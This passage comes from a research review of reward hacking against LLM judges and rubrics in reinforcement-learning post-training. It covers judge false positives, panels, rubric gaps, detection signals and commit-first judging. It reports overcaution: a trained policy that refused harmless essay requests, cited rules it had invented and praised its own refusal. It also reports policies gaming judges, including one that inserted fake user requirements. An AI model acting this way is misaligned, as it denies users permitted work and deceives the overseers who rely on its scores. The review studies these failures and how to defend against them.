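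Real judges produce similar collapses. In the training run that Zhao and colleagues described, the policy answered almost every question with a short heading. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Li and colleagues in which 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. They also cite a study by Zhang in which a natural error was harmless. The tests for its programming tasks accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by about eight points. But accuracy on held-out tests was the same as with repaired tests, and the policy did not learn to write more of the wrong programs over 800 steps. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

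### Ordinary wrong answers are enough

Developers can notice strange outputs by reading a few, but *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) reports a case that is harder to spot. (A different Wang wrote the benchmark for trading agents.) Wang trained two small Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. The judges saw no reference answers, and the reward depended on how much more probable a judge made the word "yes" than "no" when asked if the final answer was correct. Wang tested 12 pairings of the two policies with eight judges, and ran each pairing two to four times with GRPO.

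The share of answers to 200 held-out problems that the judges accepted rose in all 11 pairs for which he recorded it. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, for example, the share rose from 57% to 91%. But no pair's average accuracy on the same problems rose by more than four percentage points at any stage, which is about what chance alone could produce with 200 problems, and under the weaker judges accuracy fell substantially. The table shows results for the smaller policy, which began with 33% of the held-out problems correct. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

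| Judge | AUC at the start | False-positive rate at the start | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
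| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. At those thresholds, J was between 0.35 and 0.64 for these seven judges. If their errors had been random, the policy should have learned something from each of them.

Flat accuracy could also mean that the training recipe was too weak to teach these policies anything. Wang therefore repeated the training with a reward for answers that matched the key. The larger policy improved by 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges caused its earlier lack of improvement. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its lack of improvement can't be attributed to the judges. Its steep falls can be, because nothing like them happened when correct answers earned the reward.

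Accuracy on the training problems rose early in 11 of the 12 pairs, in some from about 22% to over 40%, which would have misled a developer who monitored it. During training the policy samples its answers with some randomness, while Wang's held-out test used the policy's default answer, built by taking the most probable token at each step. In the four rising pairs he examined, training had mostly made the sampled answers more like the default answer, with no detectable improvement in the default answer itself. The early rise is not a sign of hacking either, because rewarding correct answers also produced it.

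The answers that fooled the judges look like normal schoolwork. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them to get 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in the study, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave this solution 0.82 out of 1. Of 220 such answers, 127 had a faulty plan (a missing step, for instance), 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a number. A handful were correct answers that the marking program had misread. The wrong answers that fooled the judges were usually shorter than the ones that didn't, which is the opposite of what a preference for length would produce.

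These policies are tiny by current standards, and the judges gave a verdict without reasoning first. Wang directed the project and says he checked all the results, but Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text. Wang fixed most of the analyses in advance and lists his departures from the plan, but he added the accuracy comparison afterwards. He notes that Chenyu Zhou had already found the same pattern, with acceptance rising while accuracy stayed flat, in policies trained by self-play.

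### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy?

If developers could predict how soon a policy will start to exploit a judge, they would know how long they can safely train. There are two explanations of what determines this. On the gap account, it depends on how much stronger the judge is than the policy. Kenton and colleagues, whom Wang quotes, found that judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". If so, a developer can safely use a weak judge as long as the policy is weaker still, and a judge that works today will fail on a stronger policy. On the judge account, it depends on how well the judge can tell right from wrong, regardless of which policy it is judging.

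The effects of a judge's AUC and of the gap between judge and policy are hard to separate, because a higher AUC usually means a larger gap. Wang looked for cases in which the two predict different results. He defined the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The gap is 2.40 for the small policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 1.49 for the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. If the gap determined how long a judge lasts, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second. Instead, its false-positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the second judge, which had the higher AUC. In a second comparison, the judge with the higher AUC and smaller gap again lasted longer, 37 steps against 19.

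The first of those contrasts somewhat overstates the evidence for the judge account. The 7-billion-parameter judge's errors levelled off just short of the halfway mark, which makes the time to reach it look very long. With a threshold of 30% of the distance, the first judge reached it 2.6 times sooner, rather than 3.5 times.

Across all 12 pairs, the evidence is better for how much a policy fools the judge than for how quickly. Judges with a higher AUC ended up with smaller increases in their false-positive rates (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). The gap had a weaker correlation of −0.30, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero, as does the one for speed. These 12 pairs can't show whether AUC or the gap is the better predictor, partly because of the design. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's AUC on a different scale minus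 one of two constants, so AUC and the gap lead to nearly the same predictions. The pairs also share judges and policies, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent observations.

Testing a wider range of policies would help more than adding pairs of the same kind. Kenton and colleagues were writing about judges weaker than the policy, and Wang has hardly any data on such judges. In his one pair with a smaller judge, the two models had similar ability: the judge solved 58.5% of the problems by itself and the policy solved 61%. That run did not support the gap account, but the judge also came from a different model family. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening the judge speeds up hacking, which fits both accounts because a weaker judge has both less skill and a smaller lead over the policy.

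Other evidence suggests that the policy's strength can still matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Yefan Zhou and colleagues in which a reference-free judge rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. This gap appeared without any training against the judge, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect.

A developer can't rely on the judge's size either. Within each model family, the larger of Wang's judges held up better, but the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had very different false-positive rates late in training: 47%, 76% and 89%. Testing a judge on the starting policy's answers is more informative, at least for judges without special training. Wang warns that other researchers have seen policies hack accurate judges that had been fine-tuned for mathematics.

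### A judge that taught the policy to deceive

Essays, advice and stories have no answer key, so researchers return to the method of Gao and colleagues and treat a stronger model's scores as correct. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale did this with modern LLM judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model that reasons at length before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to imitate it, then used these imitators to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

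The imitators were either non-reasoning judges, which learned to output the score directly, or reasoning judges, which learned to write out their thinking first. The reasoning judges learned by copying the gold judge's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. Both kinds agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree on a fixed test set. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge 85.9 and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge 89.3.

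The judges behaved quite differently in training. With non-reasoning judges, the old curve reappeared. Most policies reached the maximum score from the judge they trained against, while the gold judge's score rose and then dropped. This happened at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though with larger judges the peak was higher and the drop came later. A penalty for moving away from the original policy didn't prevent the drop.

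With reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then suddenly much faster, and it stayed high. This was a complete success by the experiment's standard, but the graphs alone were not enough to show that reasoning judges solve the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs of the best policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. When asked for a harmless short essay, it refused, cited a rule it had invented to forbid that request, and added praise for the refusal, presented as an independent assessment. The researchers found the same tactic throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected, and the gold judge gave those outputs high marks.

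The experiment used the gold judge both to train the imitators and to evaluate the final policies, so it couldn't reveal weaknesses that the imitators shared with the gold judge. One comparison supports this explanation. When the researchers trained reasoning judges on the gold judge's scores alone, without its written reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model's agreement with the gold judge was only slightly lower (85.1 instead of 85.9), but the policies went back to ordinary hacking, which the gold judge could detect. Training on the reasoning seems to have made the imitators similar enough to the gold judge that the same outputs got undeserved high scores from both. Longer reasoning had a similar effect. Policies whose judges reasoned for about 1,000 tokens got higher gold scores on average than those whose judges used 40 or 200.

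The tactic also worked on a judge from outside the experiment, so shared training does not fully explain its success. The researchers entered the Llama policy in the newer version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The benchmark's prompts and pairwise format both differed from those in the policy's training. In creative writing, the policy scored 89.6% against answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored only 39.1%. Policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the transfer also depends on the starting model.

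A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, closed most of that remaining gap. It scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. These scores include Arena-Hard's correction for style. Without it, the policy won more than 95% of comparisons. The policy used a slightly different method, inserting requirements that its answer met as if they came from the user. GPT-4.1 tended to mark the competing answer down for ignoring these requirements.

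In early trials, the researchers saw policies write text aimed at the judge, so the scoring instructions already contained a rule against it and markers showing where the answer began and ended. After finding the new tactic, they rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target it, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to recognise it.

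## Do detailed rubrics prevent the problem?

Most of the judges in the previous section gave each answer one overall verdict or score. A rubric replaces that verdict with a list of small questions, which a judge should get wrong less often. The list also shows the developer what the training rewards. But a policy can still exploit the judge's mistakes on single criteria, and its answers can get worse in ways the list doesn't cover.

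### From a checklist to a reward

In a rubric, positive weights stand for what the answer should contain and negative weights for faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the judge's marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weights of the positive criteria that are met + sizes of the negative weights whose faults are absent) ÷ (sizes of all the weights added together)

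Suppose a patient with chest pain asks for advice, and a judge grades the answer with the medical rubric from the first section. The answer sends him to the emergency department and names a dose of a painkiller without a warning. It doesn't ask what medication he already takes.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's mark | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to seek emergency care | +5 | met | 5 of 5 |
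| Asks about current medication | +2 | not met | 0 of 2 |
| Names a dose without a warning | −4 | met | 0 of 4 |

The reward is 5/11, or 0.45. Without the dose it would be 9/11, or 0.82. A blank answer would get 4/11, or 0.36, because it avoids the fault.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, instead subtracts the penalties from the points earned and divides by the positive points available. This answer then scores (5 − 4)/7, or 0.14, and a blank answer scores 0. The choice of formula makes no difference to GRPO, because the two scores for any one question differ only by a constant factor and offset, which GRPO removes when it rescales the scores within a group.

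### A weak judge and a strong one

In a study published in May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own machine-generated rubric. All the weights in these rubrics were positive, so the rubrics listed faults as requirements to avoid them. In each field, they trained one policy against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, which was also the gold judge in the study by Liu and colleagues. Developers still use judges like GPT-4o-mini because they are far cheaper to run.

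A reference panel of three frontier models that were not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Any difference between the panel's score and the training judge's score therefore comes from the judging, not the rubric.

To track this difference, the researchers tested each policy on 300 held-out questions every 25 steps. They looked only at newly credited criteria, which are those the training judge marked as met in one test but not in the test before. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 90 of them, the rate is 45%. The measure is meant to err on the low side, because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it.

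| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of what the medical policy had "learned" under the weak judge. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained the same way, also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

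An exploitation rate can rise without the policy getting worse. If the policy stops improving while the judge keeps making stray errors, those errors make up a growing share of the new credits. Other measurements suggest, however, that the policy did get slightly worse. The medical policy's score on 1,000 HealthBench questions, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while the weak judge's own score kept rising. The policy kept about four fifths of its improvement, so training against the weak judge helped at first but went on too long. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

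Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a steeper fall in a concurrent study, *Rubric Dropout*. They trained newer Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. Late in that run, every answer reached the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. The headings and lists satisfied criteria about structure, which recur on many questions.

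As a remedy, they left out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut would earn a reward every time. With about half the criteria left out, the science policy's gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5.

### How far to trust the panel

The panel is also made up of LLM judges, and Mahmoud and colleagues call it a stronger reference rather than the truth. They compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on passes and on fails and has a maximum of 100. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

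The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel, which makes the last two rows of the table hard to interpret. When gpt-oss-120b credits a criterion that the panel rejects, the experts' marks give no general reason to side with the panel, so some of the 15–28% may be the panel's mistakes. The evidence that the weak judge was exploited is stronger, because its exploitation rate was much higher and kept rising, and the HealthBench score also fell.

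The expert comparison also used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against these judges, so it can't show how accurate the panel is on answers from a policy trained against a similar model. Each setting had only one training run, so the results don't show how much a repeat would differ.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The four main runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe in one sentence why each verdict went wrong, then sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size.

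In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge passed an answer that met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require an answer about a sprained ankle to recommend rest and to say when to see a doctor. An answer that recommends only rest should fail.

In 35% of cases, the judge credited something that the answer never stated. For example, suppose a criterion requires the answer to state that a medicine causes drowsiness, but the answer only tells the patient to take it in the evening and not to drive afterwards. The judge infers the reason and marks the criterion as met, although a patient may not make the same inference.

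In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. For example, a criterion requires the answer to say that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude because the air pressure is lower. The answer says only that altitude affects boiling, which would also be true if water boiled at a higher temperature there.

The judge's instructions already said that a criterion with several parts is met only if every part is met, yet partial credit was the largest group. A developer could split each of these criteria into separate ones, but that would not address the other two groups.

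The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the three mistakes are general weaknesses of marking against a rubric. That is plausible for these two judges, though language models also sorted the mistakes into types. The stable proportions also suggest that training mostly taught the policy to produce more of the loosely relevant text that judges already overrated.

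### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward a bad answer. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If the rubric checks only the name of the capital, the answer gets full marks.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this fault in the medical policy that had trained against the strong judge. For 500 questions, they gave the three panel models an answer from the trained policy and one from the base model, the same model before training. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the base model on 78.4%. In the comparison without the rubric, they also rated both answers from 1 to 7:

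| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were almost three times as long, at about 5,800 characters compared with 2,100. They covered more, but the panel rated them lower on everything else.

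In the rubric-free comparison, the judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it counts against the trained policy's style, and the 78.4% might have been lower without it. All three models also rated the trained policy's answers as less accurate, which is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, though no physician compared the answers.

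The likely cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. The researchers used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer needs, but they can't foresee every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that reward containing something, but slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% for those that reward avoiding faults.

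The policy improved most on criteria that ask for a disclaimer, meeting 25.6% of them before training and 60.4% afterwards. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy such a criterion by appending a stock sentence, without assessing whether the patient is in danger.

Answers that met more of the criteria asking for content also made more claims, including more false ones. But the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria an answer met, so the longer answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims. These are correlations, and the researchers haven't yet trained a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem goes away.

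HealthBench isn't such a test, even though 22.5% of the weight in its rubrics is for avoiding faults. The trained policy never trained on those rubrics, so their better balance can't have influenced how it writes. Its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, instead of 1.02, but its answers to them were simply shorter, at about 3,400 characters.

A stronger training judge reduces this second fault but doesn't eliminate it. By GPT-5.4's ratings alone, the medical policy's overall rating fell by 0.95 points after training with the strong judge and by 2.26 with the weak one. In science, the falls were 0.31 and 1.65. Even the best of the four policies won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with its base model.

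Another approach looks for gaps in the rubric before training starts. In the method of Yang, Zhang and colleagues, one model writes an answer that meets every criterion and is still bad. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. They tested the rubrics on pairs of answers of known quality. Rubrics that a model wrote in one go gave the better answer the higher reward 70.1% of the time, and the revised ones did so 77.1% of the time. The revised rubrics were hardly any longer, so the improvement came from better criteria.

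Policies trained on the revised rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though GPT-4.1 was the judge. The method can find only defects that its models recognise, and if the second model wrongly confirms a defect, the mistake goes into the rubric.

### Noticing it during training

Calling three frontier models on every criterion at every test is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalisation gap. At each test, the current policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy would find those answers with the rubric and without it:

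gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it would write with it.

Those answers make a good target. The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when the rubric was in its instructions, while the policy trained against the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The answers written with the rubric also stayed good during training, so a narrowing gap does not mean they got worse.

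In all four runs the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop. Across the three sizes of medical policy, stopping when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, while relying on the weak judge would have lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

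The gap can't measure what the rubric leaves out, because its target is an answer written to satisfy that rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the base model's answers when judging without the rubric.

To test a detector properly, researchers need to know when the exploitation began. In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues released CHERRL, a test environment built for this purpose and described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge marks each answer against the rubric. A second judge looks for a single planted feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds it. The program records the rubric score and the bonus separately, so the researchers can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus instead of improving its answers.

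They planted preferences for certain words, a friendly closing tone, self-praise and a fixed format. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of the four on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct. The model exploited the bonus for the planted feature in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first training step at which the bonus made up a noticeable part of the reward and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. Because that step depends on the thresholds for "noticeable" and "common", they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

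| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Exploitation began | Auditing agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | friendly tone | 1.02 | step 68 | step 75 |
| HealthBench | certain words | 0.91 | step 91 | step 86 |
| VerInstruct | certain words | 1.09 | step 116 | step 132 |
| VerInstruct | fixed format | 0.86 | step 301 | step 383 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 | step 454 |
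| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 | step 482 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful answers early in training. A ratio above 1 means it was more common among the successful ones. Policies generally took longer to exploit features with a low ratio, such as self-praise, probably because training on the rubric also strengthens whatever tends to accompany good answers. A short trial run can therefore miss a flaw that a policy will exploit a few hundred steps later.

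Exploitation was no less harmful when it appeared late. On HealthBench, training without a planted preference raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the policy that learned to praise itself fell from 42.8 to 36.1.

The auditing agent in the last column is a language model with tools for reading the training log and running calculations. It sees the questions, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the two separate scores or the planted preference. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, and then searches the steps in between to find where the change began.

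The agent found exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the fixed format, which spread gradually and had no clear starting point. General-purpose coding agents also detected exploitation in every run, but their estimates of when it began were less accurate. Two simpler monitors, which read a few answers from each of 16 steps and had no tools, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

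An audit cost about five cents, so a developer could easily afford to run one during training, but the agent sometimes misidentified the exploit. In the friendly-tone run, it reported padding with commentary instead, which could lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. All six runs in the comparison contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would report exploitation where there was none. Each run also had only one planted preference, and the supposedly clean score came from an LLM judge with biases of its own.

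## Can a fixed judge be made hard to exploit?

A developer who finds that a policy is exploiting the judge can add more judges, tell the judge to check its work, or let a program overrule the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tried several of these defences on wrong answers from the same trained policy, so the results are easy to compare.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

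Zhou used one Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters as both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths problems and then judged them without a reference solution. Training paired accepted and rejected answers to the same problem and made the model more likely to produce the accepted ones. Afterwards, the model answered 1,319 new problems, and a separate program compared its final answers with an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge had access to.

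The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed and accuracy rose by three points. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not the training method. The wrong answers that passed after training were tidy, contained arithmetic mistakes, and were shorter on average than those that passed before training.

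Zhou kept accuracy this low on purpose, switching off the model's reasoning mode and making it reply in a short fixed format so that it would make many mistakes on a familiar task. When the models could reason first, they started at 76–88% correct and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the model started at 89% and the judge's pass rate ended slightly below the model's accuracy.

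A short calculation explains why accuracy matters so much. Let A be the policy's accuracy, and let FPR and FNR be the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. The judge passes most of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones:

pass rate = A(1 − FNR) + (1 − A)FPR

Subtracting A from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − A)FPR − A × FNR

Since FPR is at most 1 and the subtracted term is never negative, the gap can't exceed 1 − A. In the worked example from the first section, the judge ended up accepting 90% of wrong answers and rejecting 5% of correct ones, with answer accuracy at 20%. The gap was 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.71, against a limit of 0.8. Zhou measured a gap of 0.735 where the limit was 0.79.

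This limit holds for any judge, so it doesn't show that a judge is sound. In one run with reasoning, the gap was only 8.6 points because the policy made few mistakes, but the judge still accepted 54% of them.

Low accuracy also occurs without any suppression, when the task is hard enough. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasoned freely solved about 30% of recent programming problems. When it judged its own solutions, before any optimisation, it passed 27.5 percentage points more than were correct. When Zhou then had the judge choose the best of 16 programs for each problem, this gap grew to 59 points, but the chosen programs passed the hidden tests only 29% of the time, compared with 27% for a single attempt.

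Training results also vary between runs. When Zhou repeated the self-training with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

### Adding more judges

The model may have learned only its own weaknesses, so Zhou gave the wrong answers to judges that had played no part in the training. The table shows the share they accepted.

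| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of the 4B, Llama and Gemma judges, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Across all three, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training. A larger judge from the same family did better, as in Haosen Wang's experiments, but still accepted three quarters of them.

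Panels fail here because a judge without a reference answer mostly assesses how plausible an answer looks, and different models find similar things plausible. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible and half look clumsy, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible half and 10% of the clumsy half, for a false-positive rate of 50%. If the judges err independently within each half, all three accept 73% of the plausible half and almost none of the clumsy half. That is 36.5% of all wrong answers, compared with 12.5% if their errors were fully independent. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the same three judges jointly accept 73% of them, twice the earlier share.

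Zhou proves more generally that no voting rule avoids the problem if the judges share such a signal and an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection.

If the judges in the real panel had erred independently, they would have jointly accepted about 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% after it. The measured rates were 44% and 55%. Shared errors therefore mattered most before training. By the end, each judge accepted so many wrong answers that even independence would have helped little. Training directly on the panel's unanimous approval was no better. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter judge, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

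Judges share errors even when nobody has optimised against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine frontier models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. For every pair of judges he computed the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation:

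effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

More judges of the same kind would barely help, because the formula can never exceed 1/r, about 2.6 here. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On three other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a developer needs labelled data to identify it. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

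Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of sentences that people also disagree about. But the nine judges did only slightly better, at 2.67 votes, on the items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

Newer models are more accurate but don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models make different mistakes. The mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than the three frontier judges (91.5% against 93.3%), so independence alone doesn't help much if the extra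 judges are inaccurate.

Panels can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet together they beat every individual judge. However, that panel assessed a fixed body of work, whereas a policy in training changes its answers until the panel accepts them.

### Making the judge answer first

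One defense is to tell the judge to solve the problem itself before marking the answer, and to reject the answer if unsure. Zhou tested this on 128 problems, with the candidate answer visible to the judge. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

He then required the judge to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and to accept the candidate only if the two matched. With this one change, called commit-first judging, the false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the model was the same and the candidate was still visible. Hiding the candidate until the judge had finished worked equally well, and on the full test set that version accepted 97% of the correct answers.

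This method also has a limit on how often it passes wrong answers. A judge that works independently and accepts only exact matches can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was 7% here. The measured rate was lower because two solvers who both go wrong rarely arrive at the same number. The judge that was only told to recompute had a rate ten times the limit, which means its supposedly independent solution had followed the candidate's answer.

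Other studies suggest that instructions do little once a judge has seen a misleading cue. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined judges that could see an earlier score for the same work. It tested remedies on one model and one task, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the earlier score's influence.

Changing the order of a judge's output can work better than changing its instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on automated prompt improvement, describes a judge that rated 54 code repositories. Four rounds of rewriting its rubric did not improve its ratings. When Wahi made the judge give its reasons before its score, its ratings exactly matched the reference on 28 repositories instead of 23. The gain is small, and a model had produced 39 of the 54 reference ratings.

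Zhou also used the version of the judge with the hidden candidate as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the inflation never began. But the policy's accuracy didn't improve over the two short rounds of training.

These results come from a favourable case, in which the judge could solve 93% of the problems when allowed to reason and the policy solved about 20%. The judge could therefore check the policy's answers against its own, which were usually right. A developer who wants to train a policy beyond the judge's ability can't rely on this. On the programming problems, having the judge commit to its own solution first lowered the best-of-16 gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

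### When the judge's own answer is wrong

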